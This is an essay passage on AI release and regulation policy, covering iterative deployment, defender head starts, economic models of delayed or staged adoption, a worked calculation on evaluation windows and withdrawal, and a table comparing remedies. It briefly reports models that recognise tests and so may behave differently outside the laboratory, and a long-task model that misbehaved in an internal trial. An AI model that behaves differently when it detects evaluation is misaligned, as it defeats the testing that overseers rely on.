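OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI improves in a series of steps, so people learn to make the next system safe by using the current one, and society gets time to adapt. If regulators held back three models in a row and then released the fourth, the public would encounter all the new abilities at once.

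Real use reveals things that tests miss. After about two years of giving developers access to GPT-3 and other early models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that, when staff tried it out, behaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. But this was a small internal trial, with no outside customers to object to the pause, so it shows the value of use more clearly than the value of a public launch.

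Releasing a model early also gives it to defenders. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, though it did so before the public had the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to explain why it matters who gets a model first. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better model at the same time therefore doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off. In the paper's calculations, a head start for defenders beats both immediate public release and withholding the model from everyone. The paper takes its estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so its ranking of these options is more informative than the exact numbers.

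Giving defenders a head start has a weakness because someone has to choose which defenders get early access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model, copy it or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software goes without. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. Within a year, 61% of these attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders, so an open release would give new abilities to a larger share of the defenders than of these attackers. It would also help casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get those abilities. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, is best under some assumptions.

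In Commey's model, short head starts also often fail. Suppose the chosen defenders take 90 days on average to put protections in place. Under his baseline for attackers, a 30-day head start gives a defender about a 27% chance of finishing before both the public release and the attackers' own substitute. A 90-day head start raises that chance to 57%.

Delaying a release may also let rivals take the lead. OpenAI worries about authoritarian governments pulling ahead of democracies, and even a one-month wait would use up a noticeable part of the American lead over open Chinese models. This argument is weaker if only customers have to wait, because the developer can keep working on its next model.

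### Does learning take time, or use?

Economists disagree about delay largely because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy where each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

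A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds

(chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if stuck).

In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The risk in the first year is therefore 1%. If no disaster happens, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 13% after ten years and about 8% after 20. They assume that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to reach all of them.

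That figure is for a new technology that grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one. If the new one grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its benefits keep growing, society loses relatively little by starting late. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time.

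The 40-year figure doesn't apply to a single AI model. The result depends on how many users are unable to switch back. If every sector could switch back at once, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse.

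Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm shows up only through use. In his two-period model, a government chooses how widely to allow AI in the first period, and wider use raises the chance of noticing any harm before the second.

Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 4, and the government values the second period at 90% of the first. Let p be the chance that the technology is harmful. Without learning, the government should allow it only if p is below 25%. If it can learn from use and reverse its decision, full release is worthwhile when

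1 − 4p + 0.9(1 − p) ≥ 0,

which holds up to about 39%. The first part is the expected result of the first period. The second is the benefit of carrying on, which the government gets only if the technology proves harmless. It accepts a likely loss at first because the knowledge is worth having.

The answer changes if nobody can reverse the first period's use. At a 20% chance of harm, an optimistic government should slow down and begin at about 69% of full scale. At 26%, a mildly pessimistic government should run a trial at about 47% of full scale, although it would not have started at all without the chance to learn. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* also favors small-scale experiments over a pause in development.

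AI involves learning both in the laboratory and from use. Evaluators can measure a model's hacking skills before release, so waiting can teach them something, but they can't learn in a laboratory how millions of students will change their study habits. The case for delay is therefore stronger for the dangers that safety institutes test for than for most social effects. However, Gans notes that laboratory learning works only if the product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and models that recognise tests may not.

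Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that reversible adoption becomes irreversible because an industry gains political power as it grows. This gives Collingridge's dilemma a political cause. Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI early, or keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. He doesn't estimate how fast officials lose control, and the AI industry's poor results in the 2026 elections suggest that money doesn't always bring political power.

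### Approval before sale or withdrawal after it

A government that can learn about a product both before and after launch has to decide how much to learn at each stage. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society. Testing before launch costs money but harms nobody. After launch, evidence is free, but a bad product does harm while it is being sold.

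The ideal regulator tracks how likely the product is to be good. Before launch, it abandons the product if that likelihood falls below one threshold, approves it above a higher one, and keeps testing in between. After launch, it withdraws the product if the likelihood falls below a third threshold, which is no higher than the one for approval. The same evidence can therefore justify more testing before launch but continued sale afterwards, even without any lobbying.

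That gap exists partly because withdrawal is final in their model. A regulator that could take a product off sale, test it further and bring it back would have less reason to leave a doubtful one on the market. Officials followed roughly that sequence with Claude Fable 5. Regulators therefore have less excuse for being slow to withdraw a closed AI model, which can be brought back, than a product that can't.

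In the model, an unregulated company launches at once and never withdraws, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Real developers are more careful because they can lose customers and face lawsuits. Henry and colleagues find that approval should be lenient when a good product would benefit society far more than its maker, as with a Covid vaccine, because strict standards would discourage the company from paying for tests. When those wider benefits are small, they recommend keeping the ideal standards and making companies liable for harm.

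In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study a regulator that can learn about a product's effects only after launch. It should block the launch only if the expected effect is harmful and undoing the launch would cost more than a certain amount. Otherwise it should allow the launch and see what happens. Their result doesn't rule out a short delay for testing, since their regulator has no tests to run. They also show that a company may deliberately make its decision more expensive to reverse, and give Facebook's integration of WhatsApp as a possible example.

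Legal power to withdraw a product may not be enough. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, assume that a regulator trying to ban a product without proof of harm succeeds only some of the time, because of "political and judicial hurdles". They also find that fines and bans designed to produce the best decisions after launch can leave a company with no reason to look for harm beforehand. Evidence of harm would bring the company a fine, or at best save the product from a ban but leave no profit.

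### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the chance of withdrawal matters. Suppose evaluators can have either 3 days or 20 days with a model before release. At the detection rate assumed earlier, they have a 14% chance of finding a serious flaw in the short window and 63% in the long one. The other assumptions are:

- The model has a 10% chance of containing such a flaw.
- Each day of delay costs 1 unit of benefit.
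- A flawed model does 3 units of net harm a day.
- The flaw becomes obvious after 60 days of use, and the model would otherwise stay in use for 365 days.
- The developer fixes any flaw that evaluators find before release.

If a model has a flaw, the longer window raises the chance of finding it by 49 percentage points. Since one model in ten has a flaw, the longer window prevents a flawed release in about 4.9% of cases (0.10 × 0.49). Every release loses 17 units from the extra 17 days of delay.

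| | Withdrawal always succeeds | Withdrawal succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a missed flaw | 60 × 3 = 180 | ½ × 180 + ½ × (365 × 3) = 637.5 |
| Expected harm avoided by waiting | 0.049 × 180 ≈ 9 | 0.049 × 637.5 ≈ 31 |
| Cost of waiting | 17 | 17 |
| Better choice | Release after 3 days | Wait 20 days |

The two choices are equally good when a missed flaw does about 347 units of harm (17 ÷ 0.049). Sixty days of use account for 180 of those units, and a failed withdrawal adds another 915 (305 × 3). If w is the chance that withdrawal succeeds,

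180 + 915(1 − w) = 347,

so w is about 82%. Above that, early release is better. For an open-weight model w is close to zero, and waiting avoids about 54 units of expected harm at the same cost of 17.

No reliable estimate of w exists for a closed model that people have used for two months. The withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests only that w can be high in the first few days.

The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the developer acts on only half of the flaws that evaluators report, waiting avoids about 16 units even when the chance of withdrawal is 50%, which is less than is lost by waiting. The same is true if evaluators can't find half the flaws with the available methods. A longer window is therefore not worthwhile unless someone acts on the findings.

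Developers also replace models quickly. With a 50% chance of withdrawal, waiting isn't worthwhile if the model would have been replaced in less than about 170 days. Quick replacement limits the harm only if the new model doesn't have the same flaw. However, a flaw that did nearly 6 units of harm a day would justify waiting even if withdrawal were certain. Help with a biological weapon could do vastly more harm than that, and might do all of it before anyone noticed the flaw.

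The example omits several things that could favour either choice. Evaluators might keep testing after an early release and find the flaw before day 60. Users might find it sooner, or attackers might exploit it quietly for months. The calculation uses the same daily loss from delay for every model, though a model that repairs hospital software is worth more than a slightly better chatbot. It also leaves out what rivals do during the wait, and counts a catastrophe the same as many small harms with the same total.

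### How the remedies compare

The example allows release on only two dates, and everyone gets the model at once on either date. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a regulator that can limit how fast a company expands its technology. It assumes that people learn both by waiting and by using the technology, and that the company cannot undo an expansion. A cap that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. This supports staged release, provided the size of each stage depends on what people learned in the previous one.

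The table assesses each remedy separately, but continuous access and the power to withdraw a model are more useful together. Continuous access helps institutes find problems earlier but doesn't let them stop a deployment, and being able to withdraw a model is of little use if nobody has tested it.

| Remedy | Time gained | Entrenchment avoided | Cost of delay | Scope for political abuse | Effect on open models |
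|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Little, because the developer can launch before evaluators finish | Almost none, because customers arrive on the planned date | Very low, because nobody has to wait | Low, unless officials add private threats | Small, though officials could warn defenders before the weights come out |
| Waiting period | The whole period, if it starts with working access to the model | High during the wait, but lasting only if officials can act on what they find | High, because users of sound models wait too | Moderate with a fixed end, high if officials can extend it in secret | Large where the law reaches the developer, because this is the last chance to stop copying |
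| Staged release | Often weeks, if evaluators keep testing between stages | Partial, because early partners come to rely on the model but the public doesn't | Moderate, because the customers with the most urgent need can go first | High if officials choose the partners, because access is a valuable favour | Useful only until the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can go back a stage |
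| Continuous access | Possibly months, because evaluators start during training | Some, because developers can fix problems before customers arrive, if they choose to | Low, because testing runs alongside development | Low, because evaluators who cannot block a release give officials little to exploit | Good before release, if the developer lets evaluators in |
| Withdrawal powers | None before release, because they apply only afterwards | Little, because users still build up, though officials can sometimes overrule them | None for models left alone, but sudden and heavy for users of a withdrawn one | High without court review, because one order can shut down a company's main product | Almost none, because people keep the copies they have downloaded |
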